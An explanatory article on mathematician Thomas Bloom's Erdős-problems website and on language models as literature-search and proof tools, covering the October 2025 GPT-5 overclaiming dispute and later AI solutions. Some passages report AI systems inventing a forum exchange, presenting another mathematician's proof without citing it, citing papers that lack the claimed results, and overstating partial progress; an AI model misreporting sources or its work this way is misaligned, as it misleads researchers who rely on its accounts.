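# Thomas Bloom on language models as literature-search tools in mathematics

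## Bloom's October 2025 statement and what "open" means on his site

Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs erdosproblems.com, a catalogue of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. In October 2025 a vice president of OpenAI announced that the company's language model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems from the catalogue. Bloom replied publicly that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers he did not know about. He called the announcement a misrepresentation but praised the literature search.

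His reply was about one model and ten problems. AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that no human had solved, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls three of those solutions a watershed.

### The catalogue

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed questions throughout them, as well as in letters and problem lists, often offering a cash prize to the first solver. Some of these questions are central to number theory and combinatorics, while others are curiosities. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the problems "vary hugely in difficulty, importance, and the amount of effort previously invested", and that many of the ones AI has solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website popularised them. The number of Erdős problems solved therefore means little unless one knows which problems they are.

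Bloom is a specialist in the same area, and he had years of practice with its literature when he missed the ten papers. The University of Manchester's *Thomas Bloom* page lists his main interest as additive combinatorics, which studies the patterns that appear when one adds whole numbers. In 2020 he and Olof Sisask proved that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain three evenly spaced members, the first non-trivial case of a well-known Erdős conjecture.

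Bloom began the list for his own use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he had trouble keeping track of which problems had been solved and which had been forgotten, and he started collecting them in early 2023. He put a couple of hundred on a website so that he could reach them from anywhere, "with the expectation that maybe nobody would use it". ChatGPT wrote the site's code. He gave another reason in a blog post. He thought modern techniques might "clear up many of these more obscure problems" and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that showed the limits of mathematical knowledge. An old paper can clear up an obscure problem about as well as a new proof, which may be part of why he welcomed the papers GPT-5 found.

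Sources disagree about when the site began. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the two mathematicians who ran the GPT-5 searches, date it to early 2024 in their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). There is better evidence for 2023, including Quanta Magazine's interview with Bloom and an August 2025 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, *A crowdsourced project to link up erdosproblems.com to the OEIS*, which described the site as "now a couple years old". On 19 April 2024, the MetaFilter user escabeche (2024) reported a total of 589 problems, 159 of them solved, in *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*. The site started with a couple of hundred problems, so that would be fast growth if it were only a few months old. These sources don't establish the exact launch date, and the list may well be some months older than the public site.

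On 31 October 2025, Bloom's site held 1,105 problems, 685 of them listed as open. By 17 October 2026 it had grown to 1,221, with 645 open or unresolved, according to the count Willems takes from the public database for *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

Bloom explains in the site's FAQ that he often found Erdős's own statements hard to understand or needlessly long, and that he has sometimes rewritten them into what he considers the "most elegant/easiest to parse version". He asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. He includes a problem if Erdős put it on a published problem list or offered money for it, but usually leaves out a passing "can this be improved?" after a technical lemma. Some entries are other people's questions that Erdős liked and repeated. The rewording makes the site pleasant to read, but it also makes old solutions harder to find, because the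 text on the page may match neither Erdős's phrasing nor the vocabulary of the paper containing the solution.

### What a listing as open means

Bloom updates the status of problems himself, without a committee. A reader who knows of a relevant paper can comment under the problem or email him, and he credits the reader in the entry. The site has had comments only since August 2025, when colleagues suggested them. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and the end of August 2025, and for some of them the proof was already years old. Finding an existing proof was thus an ordinary way for a problem's status to change before anyone used GPT-5 to search for solutions to problems on the site.

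Deciding whether a paper settles a problem can take some judgement. Problem 154, for example, concerns Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two different pairs have the same sum. It asks whether, when a Sidon set is nearly as large as possible, the sums of its pairs spread evenly over small moduli, so that about half are even and half odd. Bloom marks the problem as proved because Lindström proved a theorem about the set itself, and the statement about sums then follows at once from the Sidon property. A reader looking for a paper about the sums could miss Lindström's.

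Some entries carry the extra label "Lean". Lean is a programming language that mathematicians, including those in the Xena Project at Imperial College London, use to write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Problem 198, which has this label, is whether the numbers left out of a Sidon set must contain an infinite arithmetic progression, an endless run of evenly spaced numbers. The answer is no, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, found a counterexample: the set of all numbers of the form (n+1)! + n. If a progression starts at a and goes up in steps of d, setting n = a + d gives the member (a+d+1)! + a + d. Since d divides the factorial, this number is a plus a multiple of d, so it lies in the progression. Every infinite progression therefore contains a member of the set, so none lies entirely among the numbers left out.

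Lean can certify that an argument like that is correct, but not that it is new. In this case, Bloom notes that a different counterexample was already implicit in a 1970s paper by Baumgartner.

The label "open" on Bloom's site means that he believes the problem is unsolved, though entries with this status begin with "This is open", which could be read as a statement of fact. In December 2025, entries carried a disclaimer beneath the statement explaining that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website". Bloom added that there might be literature he was unaware of that partly or completely solved the problem, and he asked readers to search for it before putting serious effort into a solution. In the FAQ, he answers the question of whether the database is up to date with "No, but that is the eventual goal", and adds, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact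 unsolved".

Sawhney and Sellke write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that, in practice, "open" roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Bloom's own definition implies slightly less, since a person can be unaware of a paper without having looked for it. On either reading, the label describes what someone knows, so a problem marked open may already have been solved. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on what is now Problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He only later found a 1976 paper that had solved it, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

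The same caution applies to using the label for statistics. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, of 700 conjectures labelled "open", it had solved four and found existing solutions to nine. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects to reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include both new solutions and retrieved ones, and the 700 come from Bloom's labels, with no independent check that each problem was open.

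### The claims of October 2025

The episode began on what Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes as an idle evening in October, when Sawhney, who is at Columbia University, was browsing the site. One entry, Problem 339, supposes a set of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r of its members. It asks whether the sums of exactly r distinct members must then make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The site listed it as open. GPT-5 Pro, given a screenshot of the page, found a published solution at the first attempt. (A language model generates text on the basis of patterns in a huge body of writing; with web search attached, it can also send out queries, read the pages that come back and answer from them.)

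Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had just "solved" the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago", as quoted in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). Bubeck put "solved" in quotation marks as a joke. eWeek dates the post to 12 October, but Bubeck dates it to 11 October.

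Sellke then posted the results of a much larger search, writing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. This was also accurate, if "open" was read in the sense used on Bloom's site.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven more, and he added, "They have all been open for decades." His numbers came from Sellke, who had described the problems' status on Bloom's site. Weil evidently took that status to mean that nobody had solved them, which was false. Problem 1043, one of the ten, comes from a 1958 paper, and its solution was in print by 1961.

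Bubeck had also posted again on Friday 17 October, this time without the explanation that had made his first post harmless. About 100,000 people viewed it, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus, and many took "found a solution" to mean that the model had produced original proofs (Marcus reproduces part of the exchange in *Erdosgate*). The phrase can also mean that the model had come across an existing solution.

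Bloom answered the same day in two posts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post. Bubeck deleted his on the Saturday and said that people had misunderstood him. Marcus did not believe him. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the researchers admitted their mistake. It also pointed out that Bubeck had known what GPT-5 had contributed when he chose the ambiguous wording.

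The following week Bubeck published a longer explanation. He wrote that his posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and that he was excited about tools that help researchers navigate existing knowledge, not about AI discovering new results on its own. He said the line about Problem 339 had been "tongue-in-cheek", though he now saw that the moment called for a more serious tone. This is a fair defence of the first post, since he said in the same sentence that the solution was 20 years old, but it is a weaker defence of the Friday post.

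### Bloom's two posts

Bloom began the first post by identifying himself as the site's owner and maintainer, and called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said GPT-5 had found references "that I personally was unaware of" and that these solved the problems. Listing a problem as open on his site, he wrote, "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it".

Bloom accepted that the references behind the ten finds existed and that they solved the problems. He located the gap in his own reading, using "I personally" twice in three sentences, and didn't blame the model or the people running it. He objected to the description, and had the standing to do so, because "open" was his own label and Weil had used it in a sense that Bloom never had.

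In the second post, which was about the search itself, Bloom wrote that GPT-5 had been "a very useful tool in searching the literature" and that this had been "a valuable addition to the website". He continued, "Its literature searching ability is already useful and impressive enough". The rest of that sentence is the part that reached the press, for instance in Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*: "no need to describe it as something it's not!" In context, this is closer to an argument that the true account was good enough to publish and that the exaggeration had obscured it, though it reads as a scolding on its own. Bloom gives no view in either post on whether language models could prove new theorems, then or later.

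The Decoder misquotes Bloom as calling the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". He wrote "misrepresentation", the word given by eWeek, Landymore and the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*. The change softens his criticism, because a misinterpretation is an error of understanding. Weil may have made one when he read Sellke's post, but Bloom was objecting to what the public had been told.

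Other writers repeated the rebuke but left out the praise. Landymore concluded that all ChatGPT seemed to have done was "copy someone else's homework". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". Olson's criticism should have been directed at Weil, who presented the results as something new. GPT-5 had returned citations to other people's papers, so Sawhney and Sellke could check them and Bloom could add them to his site.

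OpenAI later described GPT-5 much as Bloom had. Its page about GPT-5 in science lists "conceptual literature search" as an emerging capability and states that the model does not solve scientific problems autonomously. Bloom kept using the tool he had praised. Sawhney and Sellke report that, soon after the episode, Bloom and Tao began posting negative searches on the problem pages, recording cases in which searches with GPT-5 and other models had found no existing solution.

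## How GPT-5 found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems

Sawhney and Sellke published an account of their searches in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* in November 2025. For each problem Bloom's site listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it. They told the model to search the internet for a solution, or failing that, significant partial progress, even though the problem was labeled "open". They used the same instruction every time and included no mathematical hints.

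They automated many of the hundreds of requests, using internal OpenAI tools and the company's API (an interface that lets programs query a model). GPT-5 also filtered the answers before a human saw them. Sawhney and Sellke then checked the references by hand. They expect that the ordinary ChatGPT interface would have given similar results on any particular problem. A few other visitors to Bloom's site were already running their own searches.

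The searches found published solutions to ten problems (for Problem 883, only to the second of its two parts) and noteworthy partial progress on ten more. Sellke's October post listed eleven problems with partial progress because it included Problem 1041. The November account lists that problem separately, since the search led to the correction of a misprint in its statement. Scientific American still gave the October count in February 2026.

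GPT-5 found a forgotten solution for about one in seventy of the problems listed as open. The references were generally accurate, and Sawhney and Sellke never saw GPT-5 falsely claim to have found a correct one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who contributed a section to the same collection, also found that GPT-5 rarely invented references, and that even an invented one could lead him to a real paper. Sellke worked for OpenAI and Sawhney has since joined the company, so neither is a neutral source, but anyone can look up the papers they list. The failures are harder to check because Sawhney and Sellke don't report how many candidates they rejected.

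### Why ordinary searches missed the papers

A mathematician looking for an old result usually follows citations from paper to paper, or guesses at a phrase that the right paper contains. Sawhney had done this with Google for other Erdős problems that looked too easy to be open. With GPT-5, he could paste in the problem itself.

Problem 339, the question about sums of exactly r distinct numbers that started the effort, comes from a 100-page paper in which Erdős and Ronald Graham pose many other problems. Roughly 700 later works cite that paper, presumably most of them for something else, and a human would have to sort through them. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne proved that the answer is yes, according to *Problem #339*, a copy of the entry on Bloom's site. Visitors had discussed the problem in the site's comments before GPT-5 found the paper with the proof.

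The solution to Problem 515 was hard to find because it used different vocabulary. Let f be an entire function (one that is differentiable everywhere on the complex plane) that is not a polynomial. Erdős asked whether there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. A 1984 paper proves a more general result about integrals of e^(−F(z)), where F is subharmonic. (A function is subharmonic if its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle; Sawhney and Sellke give the inequality backwards.) Since log |f| is subharmonic, so is λ log |f|. Setting F = λ log |f| turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ), the function Erdős wanted to integrate. The 1984 paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, and someone searching for his integral would have had little reason to look up subharmonic functions.

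The 1984 theorem answers Erdős's question only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows the value minus infinity, which log |f| takes wherever f is zero. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages showing that the definition allows this. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey from 2018 that had already mentioned the connection, on page 27.

Problem 1043 concerns the region of the plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1, for a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1. The question is whether there is always a straight line onto which this region projects with length at most 2. For f(z) = z the region is a disc of radius 1, and every projection has length exactly 2, so no smaller bound could work. Pommerenke showed in 1961 that even 2 is too small. In a brief remark between two theorems, he notes that every projection of a region approximating a five-armed star is longer than 2.386. His next theorem shows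 that some projection is always shorter than 3.30, a bound that Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1043* also records.

Many readers overlooked the remark, including the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, the main database of mathematical reviews. The remark also relies on a 1959 German paper by Pommerenke, which contains most of the work. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them.

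### Problem 750 and the missing step

Problem 750 is one of the ten cases of partial progress. It concerns graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) with some pairs joined by edges. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and a graph is bipartite if its vertices split into two independent sets, called its sides.

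Erdős asked whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though every finite piece of it has an independent set containing almost half its vertices. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 750* states the question precisely: for any function f(m) that tends to infinity, however slowly, is there such a graph in which every set of m vertices contains an independent set of size at least m/2 − f(m)? The reference GPT-5 found settles the easier case where f(m) = εm, a small fixed fraction of m.

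That reference is Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi (1982), *On Almost Bipartite Large Chromatic Graphs*. Their theorem is about bipartite pieces. For every ε > 0, they construct a graph of infinite chromatic number in which any m vertices include at least (1 − ε)m that form a bipartite graph. The result about independent sets then takes a few lines:

1. Take any m vertices. At least (1 − ε)m of them form a bipartite graph.
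2. The larger side of that bipartite graph has at least half of its vertices, so at least (1 − ε)m/2.
3. No edge joins two vertices on the same side, so the larger side is an independent set.
4. Since (1 − ε)m/2 equals m/2 − εm/2, the shortfall is even smaller than εm.

For example, with m = 1,000 and ε = 0.02, at least 980 vertices form a bipartite graph whose larger side has at least 490 vertices.

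Sawhney and Sellke report that GPT-5 made this deduction without prompting and, to their knowledge, by its own reasoning. They add that a web search before language models could not have supplied it. But Erdős and colleagues give this step in the 1982 paper, observing just before the theorem that the largest independent set is clearly at least half the size of the largest bipartite part. *Any graph with many large independent sets is almost bipartite*, an entry in another web catalogue of Erdős's problems, also states the finished result for independent sets and credits the 1982 paper. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5 worked out the step or had read it.

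Problem 515 is better evidence of reasoning during a search, since GPT-5 connected the 1984 theorem to Erdős's question before it found the survey that makes the same connection. But the survey could have been in GPT-5's training data.

### Whether this is more than search

Sawhney and Sellke argue that GPT-5 had to go "far beyond the functionality of a search engine" and apply "a genuine understanding of mathematics". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call a language model "just a search engine". He said a language model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

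They are right about the work involved. Nobody would have learned from a list of pages containing the words "entire function" that they needed a theorem about subharmonic functions, and "b > 2.386" means nothing to a reader who has not worked out what b is. Ten successful searches don't settle whether to call this understanding.

Finding a reference can take mathematical reasoning without producing a new solution, so none of this contradicts Bloom's October posts, which were about where the solutions came from. Pommerenke answered Problem 1043 in 1961, and the answer is still his no matter how much reasoning GPT-5 needed to recognise it. In Sutherland's example, the proof was his own and the model supplied a reference.

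The line is harder to draw when the step from the reference to the answer is long. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a project that used AI to work on open questions in functional analysis, has a separate category for answers that existing papers imply but do not state. It logged 116 of these, along with 140 questions that the literature had already answered and 126 full solutions. Some of these records may overlap, and according to the project, its literature searches were not exhaustive. Even so, forgotten answers evidently exist for questions other than Erdős problems.

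### What a failed search is worth

GPT-5 sometimes overstated the partial progress it found, and a human had to decide whether a result was worth recording. People can see that kind of error, but when the model misses a solution, nobody notices until someone else finds it.

Sawhney and Sellke call a negative search, such as those Bloom and Tao posted, a "soft certificate" that the literature is unlikely to contain a solution. Each further empty search makes a forgotten solution somewhat less likely, but how much less depends on how often the models miss existing solutions, which they sometimes do. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333, believing that no human had solved it. Quanta Magazine reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had solved it himself. Google's Gemini model found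 a solution to Problem 1089 in an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper. GPT-5 had presumably searched for both solutions in October, when it went through every problem listed as open.

People can overlook existing solutions even when they check for them. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions are unpublished, used language models to check that no answers to its first questions were already available. But Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist on the team, had forgotten a partial proof on his website, and it turned up in an internet archive soon after the questions were released.

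Two tests from 2026 give some idea of how often models fail to find a known result. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) had three mathematicians describe 111 results from memory. ChatGPT 5.2 with web search had the right theorem among its first 20 answers for 19.8% of the descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro for 27.0%. The team's own engine, which compares a query with short plain-English summaries of 9.2 million theorems, reached 45.0%. The scoring was strict for the chatbots, since a correct theorem with the wrong reference number counted as a miss. But they struggled most with technical results far from a paper's title and abstract, and Pommerenke's remark is a result of that kind.

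In a narrower test, *Re²Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut off research proofs just before a citation and asked models for a published result that would justify the next step. The best model succeeded in 7.0% of 200 cases. Models often returned a real theorem whose assumptions did not fit the proof, the error Sawhney and Sellke had to rule out for Problem 515. The models could not browse the web or open papers freely, so the 7.0% is a poor guide to what they could do with full access.

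More recent models search a lot even when no one asks for a literature review. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol web access and asked it to prove or refute each of 200 conjectures from recent papers. It ran a median of 40 search queries per conjecture. Some responses were more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem, so the researchers switched web search off for later rounds. They also found that some of the proofs followed closely from existing results.

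François Charton, an engineer at the AI start-up AxiomMath, told Physics World in 2026 that language models "have proven their worth at literature search". Work on the Erdős problems supports this. By the end of June 2026, a community wiki listed AI-assisted searches on 77 of them, according to *From Solvers to Research*. A mathematician can check a paper that a model finds, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, and the 2026 tests are a reason not to rely heavily on it.

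### A proof without its source

People who ask a model for a proof rather than a reference run a different risk. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe one such case in the same report as Sawhney and Sellke.

Their question was about codes made of graphs on the same n vertices. A parity check specifies some of the possible edges and excludes any graph that contains an odd number of them. They asked how many parity checks are needed to exclude every clique of two or more vertices, where a clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another.

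Proving that n checks are enough is easy. There are fewer than 2^n cliques, and a random check lets each one through with probability one half, so n random checks have a fair chance of excluding them all. GPT-5 found this argument at once, then gave a series of faulty proofs that n was also the minimum, up to a constant. It also claimed that one of the two researchers had asked the question on an online forum and been told that the answer was n. Both parts of that claim were false. When the researchers challenged it, GPT-5 produced a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 checks are necessary (rounding down if n is odd).

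The proof turns the question into algebra. Suppose that n is even and there are only r checks, with r less than n/2. The proof gives each vertex a variable that is 1 if the vertex belongs to the clique and 0 otherwise. An edge lies in the clique exactly when both its ends do, so each check becomes a quadratic equation modulo 2. The proof then adds one linear equation requiring the number of vertices in the clique to be even. The degrees of the equations now sum to 2r + 1, which is less than n.

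By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, a system like this with more variables than its total degree has an even number of solutions. Choosing no vertices is one solution, so there must be another. That solution is a clique that passes every check, and it has an even, non-zero number of vertices, so at least two.

Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a construction that uses exactly this many checks. They had wondered about the question for years and were excited to have an exact answer. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's.

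Guruswami and Gopalan concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. It might have rediscovered the argument, since Chevalley–Warning is a standard tool, but they could not tell from the conversation. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question, it gave the answer and named Alon's paper. The same family of models could therefore find the source when asked about the literature, though GPT-5 had not mentioned it when asked for a solution.

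Newer systems have made the same mistake. In *First Proof Second Batch*, by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), expert referees graded AI solutions to ten research problems. Several solutions to one problem copied phrasing, terminology and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. Other solutions cited papers that did not contain the results claimed for them. But an AI search had also helped the organisers choose the problems. They dropped one candidate because the search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. Asking for sources seems to help. Jenne and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to cite any outside results it used, and its responses averaged 3.3 citations, not counting the paper the conjecture came from.

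### Bloom's policy on AI features

Bloom did not build any of these tools into his website. In December 2025, a user of the Lean community's chat forum suggested "AI based enhancements" to the site, including an automated system to track, cite and combine people's contributions (Deleted User 968128, 2025, in the thread *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026*). Bloom declined, at least for the foreseeable future, because he wanted to keep the site relatively simple, as a "purely human benchmark".

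Bloom said he did not use AI to collect or transcribe the problems, or to generate new ones in Erdős's style. With so much online content now written or altered by AI, he wanted to keep "one small corner human". He suspected this also helped the AI systems that scrape his site, which might otherwise train too much on their own output.

The policy covered what Bloom published, and visitors could work as they liked. He wrote that many were using AI tools to help them find solutions, "which is great", and that the site would be a clean place to record the problems and any progress on them. He would not build an external site with the features the user had described, but he could imagine somebody else doing so.

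## Problem 124 and other solutions whose novelty was questioned

On 30 November 2025, six weeks after the dispute over GPT-5's literature searches, users of the Lean community's chat forum learned that Aristotle had proved Problem 124 by itself. Aristotle is an AI system from the start-up Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean.

The problem involves a choice of number bases, all at least 3, and, for each base d, the numbers whose base-d digits are all 0 or 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of one such number from each base, provided that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. With these bases, 20 can be written as 12 + 1 + 7, where 12 is 110 in base 3, 1 is 1 in base 4, and 7 is 10 in base 7.

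The answer is yes, and the proof is short. List the powers of all the bases in order of size, starting with a separate 1 for each base. Suppose that the powers taken so far add up to S, and that every integer from 0 to S is a sum of some of them. Let x be the next power. If x is at most S + 1, taking it extends the range to S + x without leaving a gap. For each base d, the powers taken so far add up to (d^m − 1)/(d − 1), where d^m is the first power of d not yet taken, so d^m is at least x. Adding these sums over all the bases shows that S is at least (x − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). That sum is at least 1, so x is at most S + 1 and taking it leaves no gap.

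Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* separately states a harder version, which it attributes to Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. This version allows only the powers d^k and higher, for some fixed k of at least 1, and assumes that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases. The argument above doesn't work here because it starts with 1s, which this version excludes. The page credits Boris Alexeev with solving the easier version using Aristotle. In May 2026 it still named no solver for the harder one.

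### Bloom's comments of 30 November

Bloom confirmed on X that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question "in at least one source", and he copied his remarks into the forum thread about the proof, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Erdős had posed the easier version on his own in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. The harder version came from a 1996 paper he wrote with three co-authors, and the AI proof did not appear to address it.

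Bloom put the solved problem at the level of those in mathematical competitions, where AI had already done well, and said people should view the result in that light "rather than anything new". He directed readers to a short human explanation of the proof on his site, which they could use to check his judgement. He also warned that a problem can be "open for 30 years" without anyone seriously trying to solve it. He could vouch only for himself, and he had written the problem on the site and moved on. He doubted that others had thought about it much.

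His other remarks were more tentative. He wouldn't have been surprised to learn that a competition had already used the problem, perhaps without its organizers knowing of the connection to Erdős, though he named no such competition. A solution could then have been in the training data, which would make Aristotle's proof less novel than it seemed. He also suggested that Erdős might have known the easy solution, meant to ask the harder question, and misstated it in 1997. Bloom called this "pure speculation" and gave a reason to doubt it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which weakly suggests that its authors had overlooked it.

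In October Bloom had objected to OpenAI describing old solutions as new. Here he knew of no earlier solution, and his reservations were mostly about the new one's importance. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was more impressed. Before Bloom commented, Buzzard wrote in the same thread that solving even a neglected Erdős problem was "definitely a bigger deal" than solving a random question from an obscure paper.

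By 2 December Aristotle had also solved Problem 481. Bloom called both problems easy compared with most of the others, but added that he didn't mean to diminish the accomplishments. He wrote that for almost all the problems on the site, AI "at the moment" would be unable to find a solution or say anything new. Less than six months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

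### Five questions about an AI solution

Bloom's remarks about Problem 124 suggest five questions to ask about any AI solution, though he has not published them as a test.

1. Is the proof correct?
2. Does it answer the problem Erdős intended?
3. Had someone already solved the problem?
4. How hard was it?
5. Had anyone seriously tried?

Lean can be used to settle only the first question, and only for the statement that somebody typed into it. Buzzard had raised the second and third that morning, when he asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to check the formal statement and for a search of the literature. Two days later Joseph Myers, another participant in the thread, argued that there is no clean division between solved and unsolved problems. Some "unsolved" problems have a forgotten solution, some follow almost at once from a known theorem, and others are much easier as literally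 stated than as intended.

### Problems 333, 281 and 728

Erdős had answered Problem 333 himself in 1977. Barreto presented his AI-generated proof of it as, to the best of his knowledge, the first case of a language model "fully autonomously" resolving an Erdős problem that humans had not. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly. Google's Gemini-based research agent, Aletheia, had already found the existing solution in early December, but its developers had not yet published their results.

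Problem 281, about systems of congruences (conditions on the remainders that numbers leave), is a less clear-cut case. People at first found no solution earlier than the AI proof, but one later surfaced. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) note in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the two proofs are different. They describe the AI work on 281 as redundant with the literature, yet their table of novel AI results lists it as an autonomous resolution. Both descriptions are defensible if "redundant" refers to the answer and "novel" to the argument. The definition of a new solution that matters for Bloom's site is a correct solution to a problem with no known earlier one, and 281 doesn't meet it.

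The solution to Problem 728 has a stronger claim to novelty, because nobody could find an earlier one. Erdős and three co-authors asked how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! k!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Barreto and his friend Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro by 4 January 2026, and Barreto used Aristotle to produce a Lean proof. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls Problem 728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system autonomously.

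The second question has trivial answers as stated. If a = n, then k = b, both sides equal n! b!, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. One repair is to require both a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. The theorem in Sothanaphan's write-up is only about the size of the gap. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many triples have k between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The trivial example satisfies that too. The construction is more interesting than the theorem because it keeps a and b close to n/2 and therefore also satisfies the repaired version.

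The construction works as follows:

1. Set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then says that the binomial coefficient C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m). (C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r.)
2. Check this one prime at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the power of a prime p that divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 12 in base 3, and doubling it produces two carries. C(10, 5) is 252, which is divisible by 3² but not by 3³.
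3. It is then enough that, for every p, there are at least as many carries as there are factors of p in any single one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k. Primes above 2k satisfy this automatically.
4. For the smaller primes, count the values of m between M and 2M that produce too few carries or lie just below a multiple of an unusually high power of p. When M is large, these bad values don't fill the interval, so a good m exists.

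These ideas have precedents. In a 2015 paper, the number theorist Carl Pomerance used Kummer's theorem and the near-random behaviour of digits to show that, for each fixed k, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. The AI proof lets k grow with n and uses a more complicated divisor, but Sothanaphan describes it as "in the same vein". The published solutions to another problem Erdős set are an even closer precedent. They show that, for a small enough constant c and almost all n, the whole product (n + 1)…(n + k) divides C(2n, n) when k is about c log n. Since C(n+k, k) divides that product, the older result already gives the required divisibility for small constants. The AI proof extends it to constants of any size, and Tao observed that the argument allows much larger gaps.

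Barreto stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments. By November 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) listed Problem 728 among problems that were "open but minor" and were solved with known methods. This reasonably answers the fourth question, but the fifth is harder to settle because people rarely publish failed attempts.

### Google DeepMind's review of 700 problems

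Feng and colleagues met all of these difficulties at once. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team, led by Google DeepMind, ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open. A checker built into the agent reduced its answers to 212 that looked potentially correct, and mathematicians reviewed those. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
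| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

About four in five of the mathematically correct answers did not address the intended question. Often the agent had chosen a valid but unintended meaning for a technical term, because nobody had given it the conventions Bloom sets out on his site. Other problem statements were faulty because something was missing from the site's wording or from Erdős's own. For Problem 75, Bloom had accurately copied the question from a paper in which Erdős misstated it.

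The researchers found checking the literature harder than checking the proofs. At one stage they believed nine of the solutions were new. The number fell as they searched further and showed the work to outside experts, each time because of existing literature rather than a mathematical error.

Published accounts disagree on the final count. *From Solvers to Research* reports five apparently new solutions and eight already in the literature, while Quanta Magazine reports four and nine. Quanta's numbers match the revised paper of 5 February 2026, in which Feng and colleagues moved Problem 935 from the first group to the second.

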